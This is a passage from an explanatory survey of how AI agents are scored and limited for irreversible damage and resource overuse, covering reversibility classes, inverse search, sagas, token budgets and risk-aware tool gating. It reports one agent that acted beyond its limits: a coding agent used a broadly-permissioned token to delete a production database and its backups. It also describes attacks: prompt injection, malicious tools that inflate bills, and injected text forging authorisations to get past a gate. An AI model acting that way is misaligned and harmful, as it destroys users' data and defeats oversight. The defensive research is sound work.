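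The choice of baseline, the state with which the agent compares the present, also matters. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent has a reason to prevent irreversible changes that other people make. Krakovna and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated sushi restaurant, in which such an agent takes a dish off the conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it. If the baseline is instead a world in which the agent never acted, an agent rewarded for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt has a reason to put it back afterwards, because the vase would have broken without the agent. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare each action with doing nothing at that one step, and look ahead for delayed effects, such as a vase that breaks two steps after the agent puts it on the belt.

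They also explain why they chose a penalty over a strict constraint. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible can't make an omelette, however much someone wants one, because that requires breaking eggs. In the office task, the manager has asked for deletions, so a budget of zero irreversible changes would rule out the task. The designer has to allow some deletions or exempt the files that the manager has approved for deletion.

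Krakovna and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds, where a program can list every state. An office's files, mailboxes and bank accounts have too many possible states to list, so researchers working on LLM agents usually rate the available tools instead.

### Rating each tool call

Some planners charge a fixed penalty for every call to a high-risk tool, but the same tool can do very different amounts of damage depending on its arguments. Waghmare and Sufi rate both the tool and its arguments. Their scheme, Reversibility Classes, has five levels:

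| Class | Name | When it applies | Suggested policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0 | No effect | Nothing changes outside the agent | Act |
| R1 | Restorable | The action meets all three conditions for exact restoration | Act, then notify the user |
| R2 | Compensable | A known further action reaches an acceptable state at a limited cost | Ask, or draw on an approved budget |
| R3 | Hard to recover | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort; also covers changes to access rights and passwords | Ask every time |
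| R4 | Irreversible | The action discloses information, destroys something for good or has another effect beyond recall or compensation | Never act without a person's authorisation |

The classes rank actions but don't specify how many compensable actions are as bad as one irreversible action, so a designer who wants to use the classes in a constrained decision problem still has to assign a number to each call.

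A tool starts in the class of its broadest effect. Rules can lower the class for narrower uses, such as running a file editor in a preview mode that changes nothing, and the first matching rule applies. The rules need care because a database command that begins with SELECT usually only reads data but may call a function that changes it. The software treats unrecognised tools as irreversible unless a trusted source has described their effects.

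Waghmare and Sufi applied the scheme to 536 tools on 20 servers that use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting agents to tools. They labelled 333 tools as having no effect, 31 as restorable, 18 as compensable, 39 as hard to recover and 115 as irreversible. More than half of the tools that have an effect are in the irreversible class, the highest in the scheme. The labels are drafts made with AI assistance, and they do not measure how often agents cause irreversible damage in practice.

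MCP already lets toolmakers describe a tool with hints, such as whether it only reads data or can destroy it. Waghmare and Sufi converted these hints into classes for the 481 tools they could compare, and 118 of the results (24.5%) differed from their own labels. The hints cannot express compensation, so every compensable tool was put in a different class. In 61 cases, the difference would change whether the agent had to ask for approval. An agent following the hints would run 20 tools without the approval required under the labels, and would ask for approval to run 41 tools that don't need it under the labels.

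People may also disagree about the labels. Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools and rated 148. His rating matched the draft label for 75 (50.7%), was higher for 67 and lower for six. Many of the differences came from assumptions about who might see a change and who could reverse it. For 139 of the tools, an AI system proposed the ratings and Sufi approved them in batches. Waghmare and Sufi therefore do not treat the match rate as a measure of accuracy or independent agreement, or as proof that the scheme is invalid.

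The disagreement was greatest for the 31 tools labelled restorable. Sufi kept only one in that class and moved 15 to compensable, 10 to hard to recover and five to irreversible. This is probably the most worrying result of the review, because restorable is the only class in which the agent changes something without asking first. The software passed all 738 checks of its rules, but Waghmare and Sufi derived the expected answers from the same rules, so the checks show only that the software follows them.

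### Replaying recorded runs

Waghmare and Sufi then applied their rules to 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an older model. Of these, 1,046 came from AgentDojo and 1,112 from τ²-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telephone company. Across both benchmarks, 1,209 runs were benign and 949 contained an injected attack. The attacker's goal was achieved in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those successes to a particular action.

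The tested version includes a session guard. Once the agent has read any data, the guard treats every action that could send data outside as irreversible, unless the destination is on an approved list. The table counts an approval point whenever a policy would have required the user's approval before a recorded call.

| Policy | Linked attack actions stopped for approval, of 29 | Approval points in 1,209 benign runs | Successful benign runs with no approval point, of 770 |
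|---|---|---|---|
| Ask before high-severity actions | 9 | 1,087 | 312 |
| Ask before every write | 18 | 1,895 | 118 |
| Session guard | 29 | 1,904 | 119 |
| Session guard, with web visits as ordinary reads | 18 | 1,891 | 119 |

The session guard caught 11 more attack actions than the simple rule of asking before every write, but required nine more approval points. All 11 came from AgentDojo's Slack setting and depended on treating a web visit as a possible leak. When web visits were counted as ordinary reads, the number caught fell back to 18. The guard's advantage over the simple rule was therefore in catching possible leaks, and the replay gives no evidence that the classes are better at preventing lost files or money.

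It also doesn't show that the classes would reduce interruptions. Waghmare and Sufi had hoped they would, but report that the results do not support this. The guard would have asked about 1.6 times per benign run and interrupted roughly 85% of the benign runs that originally succeeded. They did not rerun the agents, so they can't say what an agent would have done after a pause, whether users would have answered sensibly or how much harm the guard would have prevented. They also chose how to map the benchmark's tools to classes, and the 29 runs were selected and came from a single model.

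### Searching for an inverse

A label assigned beforehand can miss facts about the current state, such as whether a ticket is still refundable. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, present a system that looks for a sequence of actions that would undo the proposed one before allowing it. A person first writes down how each tool's effects could be reversed. At every turn, the software updates its record of the current state and searches backwards from the proposed actions, scoring each step of a possible recovery:

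| How the agent could undo the effect | Score of the step |
|---|---|
| Another tool reverses it exactly | w |
| The agent can reverse it while a stated condition holds | w if the condition holds, otherwise 0 |
| Another tool compensates for it at some loss | w(1 − ℓ) |
| It can't, because the action uses up something irreplaceable | 0 |
| It can't, because the effect is outside the system, such as an email | 0 |

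The weight w, between 0 and 1, represents confidence in the description, and ℓ is the share lost in compensation. The score of a whole recovery sequence π is that of its weakest step:

$$\phi(\pi)=\min_{u\in\pi}\phi(u)$$

POLAR refuses the action if it finds no sequence with a score of at least 0.80. Suppose a curator gives flight cancellation a weight of 0.95. With a loss of 0.1, the score is 0.855 and the booking goes ahead, but with a loss of 0.2, the score is 0.76 and POLAR refuses it. Kang and colleagues chose a fixed threshold, whereas calibrated stopping rules set theirs from past runs.

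Taking the minimum means that losses do not accumulate. Ten bookings that each score 0.855 also score 0.855 together, although the user would pay ten cancellation fees to undo them. POLAR adds up losses along each recovery path but uses the total only to choose among paths that have already passed the threshold. A budget for the whole run would need to limit that total.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on the three τ²-bench domains. Average task reward, measured from 0 to 1, rose in eight of the 18 model-domain combinations. On airline tasks, four weaker models gained between 0.11 and 0.18. The two strongest models lost 0.07 and 0.12 on airline tasks and more than 0.20 on retail tasks. In the retail domain, POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges because they have effects outside the system, even though customers have good reasons to ask for them.

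The gains may have little to do with the search for an inverse. In a further test on airline tasks, Kang and colleagues removed every relation except exact reversal. The airline has no exact reversals, since rebooking a cancelled flight creates a new reservation number. POLAR therefore refused nearly every change, yet the reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system. A weak agent may do better on this benchmark when it makes fewer changes. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that reward does not measure prevented harm, and nobody labelled the blocked actions as harmful or harmless. POLAR also never carries out the recovery sequences it finds, so an approved action may still be irreversible.

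### Compensating for a failed plan

Sometimes the individual actions succeed but the plan as a whole fails. A travel agent program may book a hotel and a train and then discover that the flight has sold out. Chang and Geng (2025), in *SagaLLM*, borrow a remedy from database research, the saga, which Garcia-Molina and Salem introduced in 1987. Each step T<sub>i</sub> has a compensating step C<sub>i</sub>. If step T<sub>j</sub> fails, the system runs the compensating steps in reverse order:

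$$C_{j-1},\;C_{j-2},\;\dots,\;C_1$$

In the travel example, the system cancels the train and then the hotel. To make this possible, SagaLLM keeps a record outside the language model of what each step did, how to offset it and what offsetting it requires. It also records which steps depend on which others, so it can work out what a failure affects. A model relying only on its own context might forget the hotel booking by the time the flight failed.

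Chang and Geng describe the result as a coherent return to the original state, but the return is exact only if every compensating step fully undoes its action. If the hotel charges $40 for cancelling and the train company $15, the traveller loses $55. A planner can lower this cost by changing the order of the steps. If the flight is the only booking likely to fail, and fails one time in ten, booking it last costs an average of $5.50 in cancellation fees, while booking it first avoids them because there is nothing yet to cancel. For the same reason, a planner should leave steps that cannot be undone until the others have succeeded. In the office task, the agent would finish checking the files before deleting any of them.

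### The reversibility ratio

Zhai and colleagues propose a measure of how much freedom an agent's tools leave it to change course. The reversibility ratio of a task T is

$$\rho(T)=\frac{\text{tools that change nothing or have an exact inverse}}{\text{all tools available for the task}}$$

An office agent might have five tools: file search, file reading, file creation, file deletion and email sending. If the agent can't restore deleted files, deletion and email are both irreversible, so the ratio of safe tools to all tools is 0.6. A reliable backup makes deletion reversible and raises the ratio to 0.8.

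The ratio is easy to compute before a run, but it counts the agent's tools rather than its actions, so an agent that sends no emails has the same ratio as one with the same tools that sends a hundred. Zhai and colleagues argue that a run of n actions should contain, on average, at least (1 − ρ)n actions with unavoidable costs. This follows from the definition only if the agent uses its tools about equally often. With a ratio of 0.8, the claim implies an average of at least ten such actions in a run of 50, but an agent that spends most of its time reading files would take far fewer.

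They tested the idea on simulated tools, with tasks in which the user changes the request after the agent has taken an action it can compensate for but not undo. For example, the user asks for an outdoor barbecue after the agent has sent out a proposal for an indoor dinner. The table gives average scores with DeepSeek-V3 as the agent. A separate instance of the same model scored the results from 1 to 5.

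| Response to the changed request | ρ = 1.00 | ρ = 0.75 | ρ = 0.50 | ρ = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undo back to the earliest conflicting action | 3.70 | 3.06 | 2.84 | 2.92 |
| Undo everything and start again | 3.93 | 3.07 | 2.80 | 2.67 |
| Continue without undoing anything | 3.70 | 2.78 | 2.96 | 2.92 |
| Know about the change from the start | 3.89 | 3.83 | 3.52 | 3.36 |

Scores were generally lower when more of the tools had lasting effects. But they also fell for the agent that knew about the change from the start and had nothing to undo, so irreversibility cannot explain the whole decline. At the two lowest ratios of tools with lasting effects, continuing without undoing anything did at least as well as undoing the conflicting action. The clearest benefit of a partial undo was the work it saved. Across the main experiment, it discarded an average of 0.78 completed steps per run, compared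 with 11.41 for starting again.

### Saving a copy first

A deletion can cost much less if the agent saves a copy first. Suppose losing a contract would cost an office $5,000. If the agent has saved a copy that works 99% of the time and takes $10 of staff time to restore, the expected cost of deleting the contract falls to 0.99 × $10 + 0.01 × $5,000, or about $60. The agent makes the same tool call with or without a copy, so the planner's state has to include whether a usable copy exists.

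Waghmare and Sufi let an office lower an action's class to restorable if a copy is saved first. The office must declare what it will save, how it will restore it and how long it will keep the copy. The original class applies unless the software receives confirmation that the copy exists before the action goes ahead. A copy of a file doesn't lower the class of a payment or a disclosure. In the replay, only 15 of 59 additions to files met the conditions for a private copy, and one of those was in a benign run. Saving copies would therefore have spared users only one approval across all 1,209 benign runs.

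Restoring the copy can itself do damage. Waghmare and Sufi ran recovery tests on four versions of a text file, and each outcome in the table was the same for all four.

| After the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nobody has edited the file since | Merge the versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody edits the file | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
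| A colleague edits another paragraph | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | Agent's edit removed, colleague's work kept |
| A colleague edits the same line | Colleague's work lost | File left alone | File left alone |

A database test had a similar result. The agent created a table and someone else added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to its original state but also erased the new row. A test that compared only the starting and final states would count this as a perfect recovery. As in the sushi restaurant, the starting state is a poor baseline when other people are also making changes. The researchers' test software did the restoring and merging, which the classifier can't do. They did not test two people editing at the same moment.

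Keeping a copy can also defeat the purpose of the deletion, as when the office is clearing out old customer files to protect privacy. Keeping the copy for a short period is a reasonable compromise, but the deletion becomes irreversible when that period ends.

A backup may not protect data from an agent that can delete both. PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use for reservations and customer records. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, its founder, Jer Crane, reported that the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database and backups on 24 April 2026 with a single call to its cloud provider, Railway.

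The agent was working in a staging environment, which developers use for testing, when it ran into a problem with login credentials. Techzine's *AI agent deleted production environment after acting autonomously* describes how it tried to fix the problem itself with an access token that was meant for a limited function but had broad permissions. Railway's interface did not ask for confirmation, and the agent's call deleted both the live data and the backups because they were on the same storage volume.

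PocketOS still had a three-month-old backup. Jacobs reported in *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* that Crane spent hours with customers rebuilding the bookings made since then from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Meanwhile, some rental companies could not find the records of people who had come to collect their cars.

Crane also published the agent's explanation, in which it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the staging environment. A language model's account of its earlier behaviour is weak evidence of what caused it, but the arrangement of the backups is enough to explain why the mistake did so much damage. An office that checked only whether backups existed, and not whether they would survive the deletion, would have rated this deletion as restorable.

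## Resource overuse as a cost

Resource use is usually irreversible too, because providers seldom refund model calls. But it is easier to score than privacy leakage or other irreversible actions. Providers report how many tokens each call used and a clock measures the time taken, whereas scoring a leak or a deletion requires judging what someone can infer or restore.

### What an agent can overuse

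| Resource | In the office task | How it adds up over a run |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | Text that the model reads (input) and writes (output) | Sum over all calls |
| Tool calls | Folder listings, file openings, emails | Sum over all calls |
| Money | Charges for the model and the scanning service | Sum of all charges |
| Time | The wait until the contractor has the summary | Sum for steps in sequence, but parallel steps overlap |
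| Capacity of other people's systems | Load on a shared server or an outside website | Depends on who else is using the system |

Money adds up simply, so ten calls at two cents each cost 20 cents in any order. Privacy leakage rarely does, because a detail reveals more to a recipient who already has others. Some resources don't add up like money either. Two sub-agents that work side by side for ten minutes use 20 minutes of computing time but delay the manager by only ten. Peak memory doesn't add up over time, since a computer needs room only for the largest amount in use at one moment.

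The gap between two agent systems can depend heavily on which resource is measured. In *Resource Constraints and Performance in Agentic AI Systems*, Salman, Halgamuge and Susnjak (2026) ran two complete agent systems, OpenClaw and NanoBot, on the same 23 prompts. On average, OpenClaw took about three times as long as NanoBot and its peak memory use was about 19 times as high.

Resource use is also harder to count when several people or agents share a quota. The remaining quota may fall between an agent's steps because another user has drawn on it, and an agent that stays within its own allowance can still use up the last of what another user needs. A monthly cap on the shared account acts too late to stop a single run from overspending because, as Microsoft points out in a post on controlling the cost of agent runs, the total that triggers the cap arrives after that run has finished.

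The agent's bill also leaves out the load it puts on third parties. If an agent requests the same page from a free public website a thousand times, the website's other users may have to wait. In tests with malicious tools, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, measured up to 658 times the normal output tokens per request, 100–560 times the energy and 35–74% occupancy of a working memory that requests share, while the agents usually still completed their tasks. Designers who want to include this load have to count it separately, for example with a limit on requests to each outside system, even free ones.

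### Prices that nobody knows beforehand

Software can count the tokens it is about to send to a model, but it can't determine the length of the answer in advance. *Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) handles this by reserving a cautious estimate before each call. The software refuses the call if the estimate exceeds the balance, and otherwise deducts the amount the provider reports afterwards.

By default, Khan's software reserves four to six times the actual cost of a call. Suppose an agent has $1 left, each call costs 10 cents and the software reserves 50 cents per call. After six calls, the software refuses the next one because only 40 cents remain, enough to pay for four more calls. An estimate that adapts to earlier calls lowers the typical reservation to about twice the actual cost. Counting tokens with the model's own tokenizer (the software that splits text into tokens) brings the estimate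 within about 10% of the actual cost, but adds roughly 0.9 to 1.7 seconds to each call.

Reasoning models are harder to limit in this way. Providers charge for hidden reasoning tokens, and the usual cap on answer length doesn't cover them. Khan recommends using the provider's reasoning controls as the main limit and the software as a second safeguard.

The cost of a whole task is even harder to predict. Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, ran eight models four times on each of 500 software problems from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. On average, a model's most expensive run on a problem cost about twice as much as its cheapest, and in extreme cases one run used 30 times as many tokens as another on the same problem. Models' forecasts of their own token use, made before starting, correlated only weakly or moderately with actual use (0.39 at best) and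 were systematically too low.

Human estimates of difficulty didn't predict token use well either. Of the problems that experts expected a developer to solve in under 15 minutes, 6.7% took more tokens than the average problem rated at over an hour. Newer models have replaced most of those tested and may forecast better, but token use varies between runs of the same model on the same problem, which would limit any forecast.

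*Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026) offers some more encouraging evidence. It reports that a cheap probe can help predict the cost of a new coding task, and suggests that careful task specification can substantially reduce token use on some tasks. The office manager could likewise specify the task more carefully by naming the folders to clear and the date before which a file counts as old.

### The remaining budget as part of the state

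A planner needs to know how much of its budget is left. If b<sub>t</sub> is the balance before step t and c(a<sub>t</sub>) is the cost of the action taken, the balance afterwards is

$$b_{t+1}=b_t-c(a_t)$$

Two runs that have reached the same folder with different balances are in different states, because the agent can afford different things next.

Suppose the office agent has to find the expiry date in a badly scanned contract. A quick reading costs $1 and finds the date half the time. A careful reading costs $3 and finds it 90% of the time. The agent can try again after a failure, and the attempts are independent.

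| Money left | Chance of success, starting with a quick reading | Chance of success, starting with a careful reading | Best next action |
|---|---|---|---|
| $4 | 95% | 95% | Quick, because it spends less on average |
| $3 | 87.5% | 90% | Careful |
| $2 | 75% | Not affordable | Quick |
| $1 | 50% | Not affordable | Quick |

These figures come from working backwards from the smallest balance. With $2, the agent can afford two quick readings, and at least one succeeds 75% of the time. With $3, starting with a quick reading gives a success rate of 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.75, or 87.5%, which is lower than the rate for one careful reading. With $4, the agent can afford one of each, so the order doesn't affect the chance of success. But starting with the quick reading costs $2.50 on average, compared with $3.10 for starting with the careful one.

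As the balance falls, the best action changes from a quick reading to a careful one, then back to a quick one. A rule that made the agent thriftier as its balance fell would wrongly choose the quick reading at $3, where a failure leaves too little money for a careful one. Planners that search within a budget compare actions in this way over much longer runs, and budget-aware training aims to make the model's own choices depend on the balance.

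An agent that delegates work also has to divide its balance, and the shares must not add up to more than it holds. Sub-agents that work at the same time can easily overspend. If two of them check a shared balance of $1 before either has paid, each may conclude that it can spend 80 cents. Khan reproduced this fault with an unprotected counter, and all 30 runs went over the limit. None of 30 runs did when the counter was locked so that only one sub-agent at a time could check and change the balance.

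Khan's own software, written in the programming language Rust, prevents the fault because a program that uses the same budget twice will not compile. This protects developers who forget the lock, but it does not lower the bill any more than a correct lock would. None of the agent frameworks that Khan surveyed for overruns is written in Rust.

### How overruns happen

Khan collected 63 incidents from 2023 to 2026, across 21 agent frameworks, in which users reported on GitHub that an agent had run over budget. The other 47 entries in the collection mostly concern missing or faulty budget features. The table shows the most common mechanisms among all 110 entries.

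| Mechanism | Entries | Frameworks |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated retries | 27 | 12 |
| Spending that is hard to see | 22 | 9 |
| Growing conversation history | 13 | 7 |
| Growing stored data | 13 | 5 |
| No budget feature | 12 | 6 |
| Delegation to several agents | 11 | 6 |

In a retry loop, an agent repeats a failed call that may never succeed. Each attempt might cost only a few cents, but without a limit on total spending, the bill can keep growing until someone notices. The largest loss in the catalogue, reported by one user, was about $2,150.

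The catalogue shows that the same problems recur in software by different developers. It can't show how common they are, because Khan chose projects and searched their records partly by looking for complaints about cost. Two people who sorted the entries independently agreed only moderately on the mechanism, so the counts in the table are approximate.

A run can become expensive even without retries. At each step, the agent's software usually includes the earlier conversation and tool results in the next call, and the provider charges for that text again. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give the total input over N calls as

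$$N\,P+\frac{N(N-1)}{2}\,T$$

where P is the number of tokens in the first input and T is the number that each step adds. Suppose the first input has 2,000 tokens and each step adds 1,000.

| Step | Input tokens at this step | Total input tokens so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 3,000 | 5,000 |
| 5 | 6,000 | 20,000 |
| 10 | 11,000 | 65,000 |
| 20 | 21,000 | 230,000 |

After ten steps, the provider has charged for 65,000 input tokens, although only 11,000 of them were new. Doubling the steps to 20 multiplies the total by about 3.5. Providers may discount text they have recently processed. At a tenth of the normal price, the 54,000 repeated tokens would cost as much as 5,400 new ones, but their cost would still grow roughly with the square of the number of steps.

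Bai and colleagues found that an average coding task took about 3,500 times as many tokens as a reasoning problem that a model answers in one round. Most of the difference came from input tokens, which accounted for most of the cost even with discounts for repeated text.

Removing old text saves money but can leave the agent without information it needs. Zhang and colleagues compared three ways of handling earlier tool results: keeping them in full, deleting them, and replacing them with short factual summaries. On tasks that didn't require the old results, keeping them in full raised the average cost by 21–36% compared with the other two methods. On 12 tasks that did require them, agents using deletion succeeded on two with each of two providers, while agents using summaries succeeded on 10 with one provider and 11 with the other.

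### Attacks on the bill and limits that stop them

An attacker who controls a tool the agent already uses can exploit the same growth. The tool returns bulky but plausible material, the agent keeps it, and the provider charges for it at every later step. Unlike the prompt injections in AgentDojo, this attack doesn't have to redirect the agent from the user's task. Zhang and colleagues could calculate a price for 69 attack sessions. Of these, 51 cost more than 10 cents, and the most expensive cost $3.40. The most expensive of nine ordinary sessions cost 2.5 cents.

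Their defence runs in the software around the model. Before each new call, it checks the size of the input, how fast the input is growing, the number of rounds of tool use so far and how much the session has cost. When the researchers replayed records of 41 multi-step attacks, the four checks stopped all of them at each of three settings. In one version of the defence, the growth check triggered first in 40 of the 41 attacks. At the middle setting, that check raised only two false alarms in 1,050 ordinary runs.

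The spending check runs only between calls, so it can't stop a call from taking total spending over the limit. In tests designed to get past the other checks, total spending reached 10.5 cents against a limit of 10. An office that needs a strict limit could combine this check with a cautious reservation like Khan's.

Fixed limits on the number of steps also interrupted legitimate work. At the middle setting, the check on tool use stopped all 60 legitimate workflows at the sixth step, although each needed eight to 12 steps. Zhang and colleagues then made this limit depend on how fast the history was growing. The revised check interrupted none of the 60 workflows, and the full defence still stopped all 41 recorded attacks.

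Few tool developers seem to include such protections. Zhang and colleagues scanned 3,830 public code repositories for servers and connections that use MCP, the standard for linking agents to tools. Only 71 had a visible safeguard of any of the four kinds. The scan doesn't show how many agents run without limits, because the software that calls the tools may impose its own.

### How a cut-off changes behaviour

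A limit that ends the run can affect an agent's choices well before the agent reaches it. Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, model an agent whose rewards and losses change its budget:

$$b_t=b_{t-1}+\max(-b_{t-1},\,R_t)$$

R<sub>t</sub> is the reward at step t, which can be negative. The budget can rise or fall, like a trader's capital. When it reaches zero, the agent has to stop. The agent can't lose more than it has, so with a budget of 10 it treats a loss of 100 as a loss of 10.

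In one example, the budget is a user's patience with an AI assistant. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give a very detailed one. The budget rises by 10 if the user is satisfied, falls by 20 if the user is dissatisfied and falls by 100 if the user is very dissatisfied. The last column is for an assistant with one reply left and a budget of 10.

| Reply | Possible results | Average result | Average result for the assistant with a budget of 10 |
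|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 for certain | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Very detailed answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

The moderate answer is best for a user who bears the whole loss, but the assistant chooses the very detailed one. Either kind of bad result ends the conversation, so the size of the loss doesn't affect the assistant's choice.

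If the assistant has a small budget and many replies still to come, it has a reason to be too cautious instead. Ending the conversation would forfeit later rewards, so asking harmless questions can be its best choice even though each is worth only 1. With a large enough budget, it chooses the moderate answer, as the user would want. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove more generally that a small budget encourages recklessness near the end of a task and caution when the end is far away, while a sufficiently large budget removes both effects.

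They also gave five language models a coin game. A player starts with $1. One coin always pays $1, and the other wins or loses $10 with equal probability. The game ends if the money runs out. Over three rounds, the player's best strategy starts with the risky coin and ends with $6.88 on average, compared with $6.50 for the best strategy that starts with the safe coin. But these averages count any debt as zero. If a user had to pay the debts, the first strategy would leave the user with $1.25 on average, whereas choosing the safe coin every time would guarantee $4.

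Three reasoning models (Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3) chose the risky coin first in the three-round game when the prompt allowed plenty of time to think, but chose the safe coin when told to answer quickly. Two models without extended reasoning chose the safe coin, and all five did so in a ten-round game. Jarne Ornia and colleagues offer these results as an illustration rather than statistical evidence. The prompt told the models to maximise their returns and never mentioned a user who would pay the debts, so the models may have solved the game as stated.

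A heavier penalty for the bad outcome would not change the agent's choice. In the assistant example, raising the loss from 100 to 1,000 has no effect, because an agent with a budget of 10 still counts it as 10. The designer can instead raise the reward for a safer outcome. Jarne Ornia and colleagues show that this can work if the safer action shares no outcomes with the dangerous one. Another remedy is to make the agent plan further ahead, so that it has more to lose by stopping.

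An ordinary token budget only decreases, so the model doesn't apply to it exactly. A similar conflict could arise if the agent's score ignores everything after the cut-off. An office agent with enough tokens left for one more action might delete the remaining files without checking them, because that completes the task and nobody would notice a lost contract until later. To give the agent a reason to check, the designer would have to count the loss against the budget for irreversible damage even when someone discovers it after the run.

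### Overuse and worthwhile spending

A high cost doesn't by itself show overuse. Bai and colleagues ranked each model's four runs on a problem by cost. Accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest and then levelled off. In the more expensive runs, agents viewed and edited the same files more often, which suggests that much of the extra spending went on repeated work.

On average, the eight models also used more tokens on the 100 problems that none of them solved than on the 230 that all of them solved. The difference was less than 500,000 tokens for GPT-5 but about two million for Kimi K2. Bai and colleagues suggest that the models cannot reliably recognise a hopeless task.

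Low spending can be just as misleading. In the comparison by Salman and colleagues, NanoBot did at least as well as OpenClaw at lower cost on 18 of the 23 prompts, but both systems failed on ten of those 18. A cost comparison should therefore be read alongside the number of completed tasks.

A limit that is too low produces the same kind of false saving. Zhang and colleagues tested an agent on 24 workflows under two spending rules: a fixed cap of 10 cents, and a cap that started at 10 cents and rose to 13 or 16 when the surrounding software had verified progress without relying on the agent's claims.

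| Rule | Workflows completed | Stopped before completion | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | 13 of 24 | 9 | 9.9 cents |
| More money after verified progress | 22 of 24 | 0 | 11.3 cents |

The fixed cap saved money on each attempt, but each completed workflow cost about 18 cents, compared with 12 under the other rule. The experiment used a single model and didn't test a fixed cap of 16 cents, which might have done as well on these harmless tasks. The case for verifying progress is that a run that is stuck or under attack doesn't get the extra money.

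Safety checks also cost money. PrivacyFlow nearly tripled the tokens used in an average sequence of tasks, so a limit of twice the unprotected average would stop the average protected sequence before it finished. If the checks and the main task share that limit, the easiest way for an agent to finish is to skip the checks. An office that wants the checks has to set the limit high enough to include them or give them a separate budget that the main task can't use.

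## Combining the costs and measuring rare large losses

An office that scores leakage, irreversible damage and spending separately still has to decide whether less of one can make up for more of another. A weighted sum allows such trades:

$$w_1C_{\text{leak}}+w_2C_{\text{damage}}+w_3C_{\text{spend}}\le d$$

Separate limits, like those in a constrained Markov decision process, don't.

Suppose the office counts each dollar as one unit and each leaked record as 20, and allows 100 units per run. A plan that spends $10 and leaks four records totals 90 units and passes, while a plan that spends $101 and leaks nothing fails. If the office instead set separate limits of $150 and zero leaked records, the first plan would fail and the second would pass.

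### Risk-Aware Causal Gating

Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, use a weighted sum to decide which tools an LLM agent can see at each step. Their method, Risk-Aware Causal Gating (RACG), needs a description of every tool: what must be true before a call, what becomes true after it, what the call costs, how risky it is and what authorisation it requires. Sending an email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. The software then looks for the sequence of calls, or path π, that reaches the goal with the lowest score:

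$$\text{score}(\pi)=\sum_{i\in\pi}c_i+\lambda\sum_{i\in\pi}\text{risk}_i$$

The risk is 0 for tools that only read, 1 for reversible changes such as moving a file, and 4 for actions that are irreversible, are visible to outsiders or transfer something of value. In the experiments, every call has a cost c of 1 and the default penalty weight λ is 2.

Iyer and Babu chose the value 4 so that one high-risk call would count for more than two medium-risk calls. They wanted the software never to choose an irreversible action over a short chain of reversible ones. The formula no longer ensures this with three medium-risk calls. One high-risk call scores 1 + 4λ and three medium-risk calls score 3 + 3λ, so the high-risk call has the lower score and is chosen whenever λ is below 2.

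| Alternative to one high-risk call | Score of the alternative | When the high-risk call wins |
|---|---|---|
| One medium-risk call | 1 + λ | Never |
| Two medium-risk calls | 2 + 2λ | λ below 0.5 |
| Three medium-risk calls | 3 + 3λ | λ below 2 |
| Four medium-risk calls | 4 + 4λ | Always |

In the office task, moving three folders to an archive would score 9 at the default setting, and so would one call that permanently deletes them. With four folders, archiving scores 12 and deletion wins. Raising λ doesn't help, because it gives risk more weight relative to the number of calls but leaves four medium-risk calls equal in risk to one high-risk call. The designer has to change the risk values themselves. Iyer and Babu give a formula for the λ at which the safer path wins, but it assumes that the safer path carries no risk. For three medium-risk calls the formula gives 0.5, but the correct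 value is 2.

The four-to-one rate is hard to defend here because the office can undo all four moves but not the deletion. The weighted sum also trades harm against effort. At the default setting, one medium-risk call adds as much to the score as three low-risk calls, so a safer route scores worse if it takes too many extra steps.

RACG uses an authorisation gate as well as the score. Once it has chosen a path, it hides any medium-risk or high-risk tool on that path whose authorisation is missing, whatever the value of λ. If no tools remain to show, it offers one that can obtain the authorisation, such as a confirmation step. If no such tool exists, it asks a person for help. The gate is in effect a separate limit of zero on unauthorised calls.

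Iyer and Babu tested the method on 182 synthetic tasks, 80 of which tempt the agent with a risky tool before anyone has authorised its use. The agent was a simple program that obeyed any injected instruction if it could see the tool required. Every injection succeeded when all the tools were visible. Showing only the next tool on the shortest path to the goal reduced the success rate to 25%, and RACG reduced it to zero at every λ tested. Both rates were the same when seven language models replaced the simple program.

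The gate produced this protection, and the weighted sum affected only how many tasks the agent finished. At a λ of 0.5 or below, the risky shortcut scored best on some tasks, and the agent got stuck when the gate hid the tool. It completed 89% of tasks at those settings and all of them at a λ of 1 or more. The gate depends on genuine authorisation records, and when the researchers let injected text forge them, the attack success rate rose back to 25%. The researchers also wrote the tasks, risk labels and attacks themselves, and have not yet tested the method on AgentDojo.

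### When a weighted sum is still useful

Separate limits treat every amount below the limit alike, so an agent allowed to spend $150 has no reason to spend $20 rather than $149. Three limits together can also rule out every useful plan, and someone then has to decide which one to relax.

An office can use both limits and penalties. The limits rule out unacceptable plans, and a modest penalty gives the agent a reason to reduce leaks, irreversible actions and resource use even within those limits. Some training methods adjust the penalty weights until the agent stays within the limits. Simply adding costs together is fine when they are of the same kind and fall on the same people, as with model fees and scanning fees. It is much harder to justify when the office keeps the savings and its customers suffer the leaks.

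### Six ways to measure an uncertain cost

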